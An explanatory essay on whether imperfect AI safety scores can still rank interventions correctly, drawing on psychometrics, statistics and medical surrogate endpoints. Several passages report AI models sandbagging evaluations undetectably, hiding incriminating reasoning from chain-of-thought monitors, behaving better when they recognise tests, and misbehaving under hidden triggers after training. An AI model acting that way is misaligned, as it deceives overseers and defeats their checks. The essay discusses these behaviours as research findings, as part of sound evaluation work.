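# Metric validity in AI safety evaluation: when imperfect scores still guide research

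## Safety scores and the properties they stand for

AI safety evaluation tests whether AI systems will cause harm. The testers may work for the company that built the system, a government institute or a university. They publish most of their results as numbers, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, the share of attacks that get past its safeguards, or the number of problems an audit finds. Developers use these numbers to choose between training methods and to decide whether to release a model. Regulators have begun to use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose.

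People want to know about a system's *safety properties*, such as how often it will cause harm once millions of people use it. A *metric*, or score, is a number that a fixed measuring procedure produces. A metric becomes a *proxy* when researchers use it in place of a property that they cannot measure directly, or cannot measure cheaply or in time. Much of safety research consists of trying an *intervention* (a training method, a safeguard, a new version of a model) and checking a proxy to see whether the intervention helped.

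### From harm to a percentage

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company changed GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. Part of the work concerned users who may be thinking of suicide. The safety property here is the number of people who come to harm that a better reply would have prevented. OpenAI cannot observe this number because injuries and deaths happen outside the chat, and nobody can see what the same person would have done after a different reply.

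A model's behaviour in real conversations is one step removed from the harm. OpenAI estimated that bad replies about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% as the new model and some further safeguards went into use. It counts a reply as bad if it does not fully comply with the company's written guide to desired behaviour, so the count measures compliance with a definition rather than the harm itself. The conversations are also hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Software has to pick these out, and OpenAI compares the difficulty to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test will probably catch the one who is sick and raise about 100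 false alarms.

Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also runs the model on deliberately difficult test conversations, including more than 1,000 about self-harm and suicide. These tests help find faults, but OpenAI warns that their failure rate is not the failure rate in ordinary use. A test also can't reveal a fault that its conversations never provoke. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work better in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but respond less safely many messages later. A test made up of short conversations would miss this, and OpenAI has since built a set of long ones.

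In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), another language model then judges each reply and labels it "not_unsafe" if it contains nothing that company policy forbids. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) Human experts are also an imperfect standard, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

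The last step is to turn the labels into a percentage. The new version of GPT-5 scored 91% on the self-harm and suicide conversations, and the previous version scored 77%. The addendum reports scores of 93.3% and 87.4% for the same two versions on a different set of test conversations about self-harm intent. Neither pair is the single correct measure of the two versions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a comparison of five safety benchmarks, concludes that such scores depend on the testing protocol and are not intrinsic properties of a model.

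In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) describe safety benchmarking as a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because researchers first turn an abstract idea of safety into test scenarios and then reduce those scenarios to outputs and numbers. They warn that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve its users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm in the world.

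### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced the same problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Most of the vocabulary for discussing validity comes from psychology.

*Reliability* is how little a score changes when someone measures the same thing again, for example with another grader or reworded prompts. A reliable score can still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilograms too heavy.

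*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. The classic treatment, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), grew out of a committee of the American Psychological Association and distinguished four ways of validating a test. *Predictive validity* is whether a score forecasts a later outcome. In the paper's example, a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even if the employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. *Concurrent validity* is agreement with another measure taken at about the same time, as when a multiple-choice spelling test replaces dictation. *Content validity* requires the tester to show that the items fairly sample a defined range of tasks.

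Researchers assess *construct validity* when no existing measure is good enough to check a score against. They ask whether the score reflects the intended *construct*, an attribute they postulate but cannot observe directly, or something else. Most safety properties are constructs. Cronbach and Meehl proposed collecting many pieces of indirect evidence. For example, a test of proneness to anxiety should correlate with sweating palms under threat of failure and with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class.

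They were optimistic and gave the thermometer as an example. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. They then found that it was more consistent than touch, physicists developed a theory that explained why, and touch was no longer the standard for judging temperature. AI evaluation is nowhere near this point. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that the field still lacks an explicit map of how its constructs relate to one another and to what researchers can observe.

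Forty years after Cronbach and Meehl, Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test itself. On this view, whether a benchmark is valid depends on what people want to conclude from it. Messick also named two threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the construct, as a test of responses to suicidal users does if it includes no long conversations. The score may also reflect something irrelevant, as it would if a grader gave credit to any reply that contained a hotline number. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) applies the same discipline from laboratory biology to AI safety tests, asking first what the experiment measured and then which claims that measurement supports.

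The psychologist Denny Borsboom disputes Messick's account, holding that a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this condition to HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and asks whether a single trait of refusing harmful requests exists for it to measure. The paper grants that a composite score can still rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, even where the score cannot support a claim about one component. Other critics of Messick, whom Salaudeen and colleagues largely follow, put usefulness first. They hold that if a score reliably predicts the outcome that matters, people may use it for that prediction while still debating what it measures. This position is attractive to anyone who works with crude safety scores, but it requires someone to have checked the prediction against the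 outcome.

### Why the property is hard to observe

For cars, it is fairly easy to check whether a safety score reflects actual safety. Crash tests indicate well what happens in real crashes, and when they mislead, the result is usually a limited number of accidents and a recall. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this comparison in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, and gave four reasons why AI may be different.

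The *Lance Armstrong problem*, named after the cyclist who hid his doping for years, is that good behaviour and well-concealed bad behaviour look alike to a tester. The *King Lear problem* is that a system may behave well while people hold power over it and differently once it has power over them, and nobody can safely stage the second situation. Karnofsky's small-scale example is Volkswagen's diesel engines, whose emissions controls switched on only during laboratory tests. The *lab mice problem* is that researchers have to study today's systems to learn about more capable ones that do not exist yet. The *first contact problem* is that systems far beyond human ability might behave in ways that no experience with human-like systems prepares anyone for.

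The lab mice problem has changed since 2022, when Karnofsky wrote that few systems seemed able to deceive their supervisors. Researchers now have such systems to study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected.

GPT-6 Astra now provides a concrete case of the Armstrong problem. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. If the monitors rely even partly on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could reflect better concealment. *GPT-6 Astra The System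 Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls fewer visible misdeeds together with better concealment "exactly the scary combination". However, OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. The flag count alone doesn't show how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from concealment.

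*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, defines *proxy–target divergence* as the case in which a proxy improves while an independent measure of the target stagnates, worsens or remains uncertain. Detecting divergence requires both measures, but the independent one is usually missing. Divergence becomes more likely when developers train towards the score, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

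### Three uses of a score

How much all this matters depends on what someone wants to do with the number.

*Ranking interventions* is the least demanding use of a safety score. Suppose three versions of a model fail in 2%, 4% and 8% of real cases, and a test with hard prompts gives 22%, 30% and 41%. The test badly overstates every failure rate, but a developer who picks the version with the lowest score still picks the one that fails least. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI graders to rate language learners, distinguishes two kinds of error. *Relative error* consists of whatever changes the rank order. *Absolute error* also includes whatever shifts the general level, such as a prompt wording that makes the grader harsher on everyone. Each has its own reliability coefficient, which is the real variance between the things rated, divided by that variance plus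 the error variance. The coefficient based on relative error suits rankings, while the one based on absolute error, which can never be higher, suits levels and pass marks.

A grader that favours particular systems spoils a ranking. Anand (2026) measured this in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using 350,000 judgments by AI graders on tests of general answer quality rather than safety. When a single grader scores answers one at a time, adding test items does not remove its favouritism, so reliability levels off. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, the ceiling with current graders was 0.798, just below the conventional threshold of 0.8, which took five graders to reach. When graders instead picked the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so the order of presentation needs balancing.

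*Estimating a rate of harm* also requires test cases that resemble real use, or a correction for the difference. For each category of harm, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real traffic. This improves on the raw score, but it assumes that the test requests are typical of their category. That assumption is false whenever testers have chosen the requests for their difficulty.

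Certifying a system as safe is a claim about conditions that the testers did not try, including deliberate attacks. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. In its results for Astra, OpenAI reports that the rate at which its model resisted such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per hundred. This is strong evidence for a ranking, although OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in training as well as in testing. It is not enough to certify safety, because if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds one that works can use it again. OpenAI presents the system card's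 comparison scores for harmful requests as evidence of "relative performance", and cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Most safety research needs only the ranking, so the value of its scores depends on whether they give the right order even when they misstate the amount. The 2025 update to GPT-5 is a small example, because OpenAI published both test results and estimates from real use for the same model change.

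| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies on test conversations | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% | about 80% |

The test overstated the gain in two areas and slightly understated it in the other, but in all three the version that scored better on the test also did better in use. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the same company defined an undesired reply for both columns, neither column measures how many people came to harm, and the table covers only one intervention. To find out whether a proxy ranks interventions correctly, researchers need many interventions, including some that do not work, and a separate measurement of the property for each.

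## When an inaccurate score still ranks options correctly

A score ranks two methods correctly when the safer one gets the better score, even if both scores are wrong. Some errors never change the order. If a test overstates every method's harm rate by five percentage points, the method with the lowest rate still gets the lowest score. The order also stays the same under any strictly increasing distortion, meaning one that always turns a higher true value into a higher score, such as doubling the value or taking its square root.

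Most errors are less regular. Each method's score is its true harm rate plus an error, so a test reverses the order of two methods only if its error favours the worse one by more than the true difference between them. In the previous section's example of three model versions, the hard test overstated true failure rates of 2%, 4% and 8% by 20, 26 and 33 points. These errors differ by more than the true rates do, but they preserve the order because they are larger for the worse versions.

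### Errors that depend on the intervention

Suppose methods A and B leave a model with true harm rates of 2% and 4%. A test that catches half of the harms under each method gives rates of 1% and 2%. Both are far too low, but the test still correctly ranks A as safer. Now suppose the test catches 90% of the harms under A and only 30% of those under B, perhaps because B's failures occur mainly in long conversations and the test uses short ones. The measured rates are then 1.8% for A and 1.2% for B, and a developer who trusts them would choose B, even though its true harm rate is twice as high.

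When a test misses some harms, its ranking of two methods depends on the ratio of its catch rates for them. B's true harm rate is twice A's, so the test ranks them correctly as long as its catch rate for A is less than twice its catch rate for B. If it catches 90% of A's harms, it must catch more than 45% of B's. A test with very uneven catch rates can therefore rank methods correctly when their harm rates differ a lot, but even slightly uneven catch rates can reverse the order of two methods that are almost equally safe.

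Even a low false-alarm rate can distort the comparison, because harmless replies greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful replies under both methods but wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless replies and 1% of B's. The measured rates are then 6.7% for A and 4.6% for B, so A again looks worse even though it produces fewer harmful replies. Nearly three quarters of the replies flagged under A are harmless.

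Someone who knows a grader's error rates can correct a measured rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into its estimates and lets them vary between groups of outputs. Letting them vary is essential in the example with catch rates of 90% and 30%, because dividing both scores by the average catch rate of 60% gives 3% and 2%, which is still the wrong order. To get the right order, researchers have to check a sample of each method's outputs separately, using a more accurate method than the original grader.

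Random mistakes do much less harm to a ranking. Suppose a grader mislabels every method's replies with the same probabilities and is more likely to flag harmful replies than harmless ones. Its mistakes then move the scores closer together, but only chance variation can change their order. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on country-specific risks, flipped its grader's labels at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on how often the grader disagreed with other labels. The resulting model rankings had average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

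Tone can systematically bias a score. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 AI graders to compare a reply with a copy that opened with an apology. In one example, the altered reply apologises, says it cannot help, and then supplies the requested conspiracy tweets anyway. The two versions are equally unsafe, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic one safer. In more realistic comparisons between two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points with five of the graders.

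These graders date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the problem for ranking is more lasting. When a training method makes a model more apologetic, the grader's error changes along with the model's behaviour, in the method's favour. Comparing the grader with human labels may not expose this. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that graders that agreed more with humans were not necessarily more robust. They point out that if most safe replies in the human-labelled set contain an apology, a grader that merely looks for apologies will agree with the humans.

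### Methods that hide a behaviour

Safety work is especially prone to intervention-dependent error because a method may hide a behaviour instead of removing it. If training suppresses a fault only in situations like those in the test, the fault becomes rarer in the test than in use, and the test's catch rate falls for that method but not for others.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Conditional misalignment*. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts misbehaving in unrelated conversations. Other researchers had proposed diluting the bad training data with ordinary helpful chat. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures and tested them with open questions like "How do I make a quick buck?"

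A developer who relied on the standard test would see almost no difference between clean models and those trained on diluted insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The researchers then asked the same questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure training data. The rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, they were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

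Another of their experiments came close to a full reversal. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies. The researchers then tried *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the unwanted behaviour seem requested, hoping the model would not adopt it otherwise. This cut the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the instruction was present during testing, the rate was close to 100%.

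Which model is safer depends on how often the trigger occurs in use. If the inoculation instruction were the only trigger, and the untreated model stayed at 31% throughout, the treated model would do worse only if the instruction appeared in more than about 31% of the conversations in that format. One exact sentence is unlikely to appear that often, but the frequency of triggers is harder to judge in practice because similar and even opposite instructions also triggered the persona in some runs. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that the interventions may still be worth using, since they often lower the rate of misbehaviour even when a trigger is present. Their training examples were small and artificial, but real training data also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones.

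The test itself can also be the trigger. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which a model's reasoning about being evaluated made it take fewer covert actions. Training meant to stop models from scheming may therefore lower the measured rate partly by making them better at recognising tests. The evidence is mixed. The same paper cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that openly stated awareness had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of several open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). In another study it cites, training a model on documents about how evaluations work improved its safety scores, but the model never mentioned being tested, so searching its reasoning for signs of awareness would not have revealed the cause.

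### From a correlation to the odds of a correct order

Nobody can list every error in advance, so researchers need a summary of how well a proxy ranks interventions in general. One summary is the *intervention-level correlation*, r, which is the correlation, across interventions, between the effect on the proxy and the effect on the property. Another is *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs of interventions that the proxy puts in the right order. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, calls this pair accuracy and notes that it does not change under strictly increasing distortions. Ranking accuracy equals (tau + 1)/2, where tau is Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation.

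A simple formula connects the two if the proxy and the property are *jointly normal*, meaning that each follows a bell curve across interventions and so does every weighted sum of them. For two interventions picked at random,

chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Let X be the difference between the two interventions' proxy scores and Y the difference between their true values, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is again r, so Y equals rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is independent noise. Plotting X against Z gives a round cloud of points in which every direction from the centre is equally likely. The first intervention has the higher proxy score on one side of the line X = 0 and the higher true value on one side of the line Y = 0. These lines cross at an angle whose cosine is r, and the two rankings differ in the two opposite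 wedges of that angle. At r = 0.5 each wedge spans 60 degrees, so together they cover a third of the circle and the rankings differ a third of the time.

The chance of a correct ranking is higher for pairs with a large gap in proxy scores. The last column of the table assumes a gap of two standard deviations between two interventions.

| Correlation r | Right order, random pair | Right order, large gap on the proxy |
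|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 86% | over 99% |

The teaching note *CL* (Wuensch, 2015) takes an example from Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, which had a correlation of 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

Even a respectable correlation thus makes a single comparison only modestly reliable. At r = 0.5, a researcher who compares two random methods will pick the worse one a third of the time. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same formula gives the chance that a change which appears to help really does, provided that changes have no effect on average. A proxy with a higher r therefore leads to fewer wrong decisions about whether a change helps.

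### How noise lowers the correlation

The r in the formula refers to the score as measured, with all its chance variation. Safety scores vary with the choice of test prompts, the randomness of the model's replies and the randomness of training itself. This noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of the score's reliability (the share of its variance that reflects real differences):

r as measured = r without noise × √reliability.

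If a proxy's true effects correlate with the property at 0.8, noise-free scores would order a random pair of options correctly 80% of the time. If the proxy's reliability is 0.5, so that half the variation in scores is noise, the measured correlation is 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57 and the ranking accuracy falls to 69%. If the noise comes entirely from the limited number of prompts, making the test four times as long cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the reliability to 0.8. The correlation is then 0.72 and the ranking accuracy about 75%. Adding more prompts can't raise the accuracy above 80%, because the remaining disagreement comes from what the proxy measures.

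Noise in the outcome makes a good proxy look bad when researchers check it, but doesn't make the proxy any worse at ranking methods. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of each measure's reliability. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of gene activity in yeast, corrected for noise in both measurements using a method first derived by the psychologist Charles Spearman, and found that the amount of messenger RNA in a cell largely determines the amount of protein.

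Outcome measurements can be very unreliable. Provenzano analysed 262 experiments on a consumer platform, typically with millions of customers in each group, and estimated a reliability of 0.104 for the measured effects on profit. If the errors are independent, even a perfect proxy for the true effects would correlate at only about 0.32 with the measured effects. Serious harm from AI systems is rarer than a purchase, so a low correlation between a safety test and recorded incidents would be weak evidence against the test.

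### Choosing the best of many candidates

Researchers often want the best of many candidates, for example when they train 20 versions of a safeguard and keep the one with the top score. If the proxy and the property are jointly normal with correlation r, a candidate one standard deviation above the mean on the proxy is, on average, r standard deviations above the mean on the property. Selecting by the proxy therefore gives, on average, r times the gain of selecting by a perfect measure.

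Choosing the best of 20 candidates with a perfect measure gains an average of 1.87 standard deviations over the mean. Choosing with a proxy that has r = 0.5 gains half as much, 0.93. A perfect measure used on only three candidates would gain 0.85, and on four candidates 1.03. So if the proxy costs a fifth as much per candidate as the perfect measure, it gives nearly as good a result for the same money. If it costs a hundredth as much, it gives a much better result.

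The selected candidate is usually less safe than its score suggests. It scores 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, but on average it is only half that far above the mean on the property itself. About 15% of the time, it is worse than the average candidate. Someone who needs to know how safe the selected candidate is, and not just which one to keep, has to measure it again by other means.

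### When a biased test beats a direct count

Instead of using a proxy, researchers could count the harms themselves. A direct count has no bias, but it is very noisy when harms are rare. Suppose two methods cause harm at rates of 1 and 2 per 10,000 trials, and researchers run 10,000 trials of each. They should expect one harm from the better method and two from the worse. But the counts would rank the methods correctly only about 61% of the time, tie 21% of the time and reverse the order 18% of the time.

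Telling the methods apart reliably takes far more data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urges evaluators to work out in advance how large a difference their test can detect. A standard approximation for two independent groups is

trials per method ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 1 and 2 per 10,000, the answer is about 235,000 trials of each method.

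Published safety benchmarks can be too small to reliably detect a real improvement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the statistical power of eight benchmarks to detect a fall in a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Their power ranged from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts for each model. The harm rate may therefore have halved even when a benchmark shows no significant improvement.

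A hard test makes failures common enough to compare. Suppose its prompts make the two methods fail in 10% and 15% of cases instead of 1 and 2 in 10,000. Both figures are far higher than the real rates, and the second method now fails 1.5 times as often as the first instead of twice as often. Yet by the same formula, the comparison needs only about 680 trials of each method, down from 235,000 for the direct count.

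Using a hard test to save trials is worthwhile only if the test preserves the order of the options often enough. Suppose the harm rates of many candidate methods average 1.5 per 10,000 with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a direct count with 10,000 trials per candidate, the variance from chance is six times the variance in the true rates, so the count's reliability is 0.14 and its correlation with the true rate is only 0.38. A hard test with a noise-free correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9 has a correlation of 0.57 with the true rate, so it ranks the candidates better despite its bias. The direct count matches the hard test at about 29,000 trials per candidate and is better beyond that.

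The best proxy therefore depends on how much data people have. Tripuraneni and colleagues observed this trade-off in 307 experiments on a commercial recommendation system. They compared two metrics using a measure of agreement with the long-term outcome that rewards matching decisions and penalises opposite ones. One metric scored 0.61 and the other 0.22. But the better-aligned metric showed a significant effect in only 6% of experiments, compared with 37% for the other. After allowing for noise, its estimated correlation with the outcome was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the other. In a sufficiently large experiment, the better-aligned metric would be the better proxy.

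A sensitive test separates safe models from unsafe ones, which a test that every model fails cannot do. Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical attacks. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 harmless replies in a row to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% and not 0.1%. But if the attack succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models, its failure gives no evidence about whether a model is safe. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from an attack success rate alone, however high it is.

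Bias can improve a ranking. Provenzano gives an example in which an analyst is choosing between two business metrics as a proxy for a company's profit. The true covariances between the metrics' effects and the effect on profit, which measure how much they vary together, are 1.0 and 0.8. Because the metrics and profit come from the same customers, shared sampling error raises the observed covariances to 2.0 and 1.2. Removing this bias recovers the true values but shrinks the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.2. The random noise in each value stays the same, so the analyst would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the metrics as reliably.

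In simulations based on Provenzano's 262 experiments, the biased method ordered 82% of pairs correctly, while the least accurate of the methods that removed the bias ordered 64% correctly. The bias helped because it was larger for the better metrics. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulated data, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%. Similarly, exaggerating the faults of worse models helps a safety score rank models correctly, but exaggerating the faults of safer models makes the ranking less accurate.

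### What these results assume

All the calculations that use r require a correlation across interventions. Correlations across models are much easier to collect, since anyone can run two benchmarks on 30 published models, but they may be weak evidence of what happens when someone changes one of those models. Provenzano describes a similar problem in online business. Users who click more also tend to buy more, yet a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. In AI safety, newer models may refuse more dangerous requests and also cause less harm, because their developers improved many things at once. A method that only teaches a model to refuse prompts resembling a benchmark's would raise the refusal score without making the other improvements.

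Estimating r across interventions requires many of them. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives a formula for how much an estimate of ranking accuracy varies by chance. For a proxy with a true ranking accuracy of 67%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with ten interventions and 5 points with 40. So ten interventions are too few to distinguish such a proxy reliably from a coin toss, even with perfect measurements of both the proxy and the property. In medicine, researchers who test a surrogate endpoint (a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for an outcome such as death) also need many trials.

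The candidates must also resemble those on which researchers estimated r. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that old and new experiments come from the same population, which they call a strong assumption that does not suit every application. A new type of training can violate this assumption by causing errors that no earlier method caused. Even with the same kind of error, r falls when the candidates are more alike. Suppose a proxy equals true safety plus independent noise and has a correlation of 0.8 with it across a varied set of methods. Among methods whose true safety varies half as much, the correlation drops to 0.55 and ranking accuracy falls from 80% to 69%. This is common late in development, when researchers have dropped the bad methods and the remaining ones are nearly equal.

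Finally, the errors must not have heavy tails, meaning very large errors must be extremely rare. If one method in 20 got a near-perfect score without being any safer, the top scorer among 20 candidates would be such a method about 64% of the time.

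## How medicine, online experiments and machine learning check stand-in measures

The calculations so far treat the correlation between a proxy and the property as known. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing the two across many interventions, as medicine has done for decades. Drug trials often rely on surrogate endpoints because measuring survival can take ten years or more. The standard cautionary example of a surrogate involves a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

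### The arrhythmia trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, a condition called ventricular arrhythmia. Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) reports that these patients had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications, and that they often died suddenly. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the extra beats well, so doctors expected them to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias before anyone had tested whether the drugs helped those patients live longer. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

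The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs reduced deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 heart attack survivors with mild symptoms or none. In 1,727 of them, a drug suppressed the arrhythmia, which was the surrogate measure, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to the drug or a placebo.

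After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Most of the extra deaths were sudden (43 on the drugs, 16 on placebo), the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. Moricizine later turned out to raise the risk of death too.

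Doctors had trusted the surrogate because it strongly predicted death, the drugs clearly improved it, and a plausible mechanism linked it to death. Money may also have played a part. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's view that the episode was a case of massive sponsorship bias by the drug industry. The two explanations could both be true, since a company has good reason to favour a surrogate that its drug improves.

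### The Prentice criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a valid surrogate in the same year as CAST's preliminary report. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, quotes his definition. In plain terms, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Prentice wrote his conditions in terms of the risk of an event at each moment, but a simpler version shows the idea:

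P(T | S) ≠ P(T), and P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The inequality means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. The equation is much harder to satisfy. It means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received gives no further information about the outcome. Prentice also required that any effect of treatment on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome.

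Heart rhythm failed this test in CAST. If rhythm had captured everything the drugs did, patients with fewer extra beats should have had a lower death rate, regardless of what suppressed the beats. The unreliable grader in the previous section also fails, because it caught 90% of the harms under method A and only 30% under method B. A measured harm rate of 1% would mean a true rate of about 1.1% under A and 3.3% under B. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing which method produced the model.

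Researchers have found the criterion hard to use. Fleming and DeMets say it is usually easy to show that a surrogate correlates with the outcome, but not easy to show that it captures the whole effect of a treatment. A trial that finds no effect beyond what the surrogate explains may have been too small to detect one. It is easier to show that a surrogate fails the criterion. For example, several HIV trials showed that counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, did not capture the full effect of treatment on AIDS symptoms and death. A checklist for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes the criterion as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

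### Why correlation among patients is not enough

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Breast cancer provides an example. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and if the surgery then finds no remaining invasive tumour, doctors call this a *pathological complete response*. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. At any given time, patients with a complete response had less than half the risk of a relapse or similar event of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on event-free survival.

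A complete response is a good sign for the patient who has one, but a drug that produces more complete responses isn't necessarily better. The FDA accepts the measure for accelerated approval but requires evidence on long-term outcomes before it grants full approval.

The same confusion can arise with AI systems. Suppose that one model's conversations lead to harm less often when they contain a warning to the user. Training the model to give more warnings might still not reduce harm, because it may already give warnings in the conversations that would have ended well without them.

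### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate on average and a better surrogate improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen in three ways.

A treatment may affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets describe a meta-analysis of 50 trials of early cholesterol-lowering treatments, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. On average, the treatments cut cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. Simvastatin, a newer drug, then cut both cholesterol and total mortality substantially in a Scandinavian trial. Lower cholesterol was therefore a correct sign of lower mortality for simvastatin but a misleading one for the older treatments as a group.

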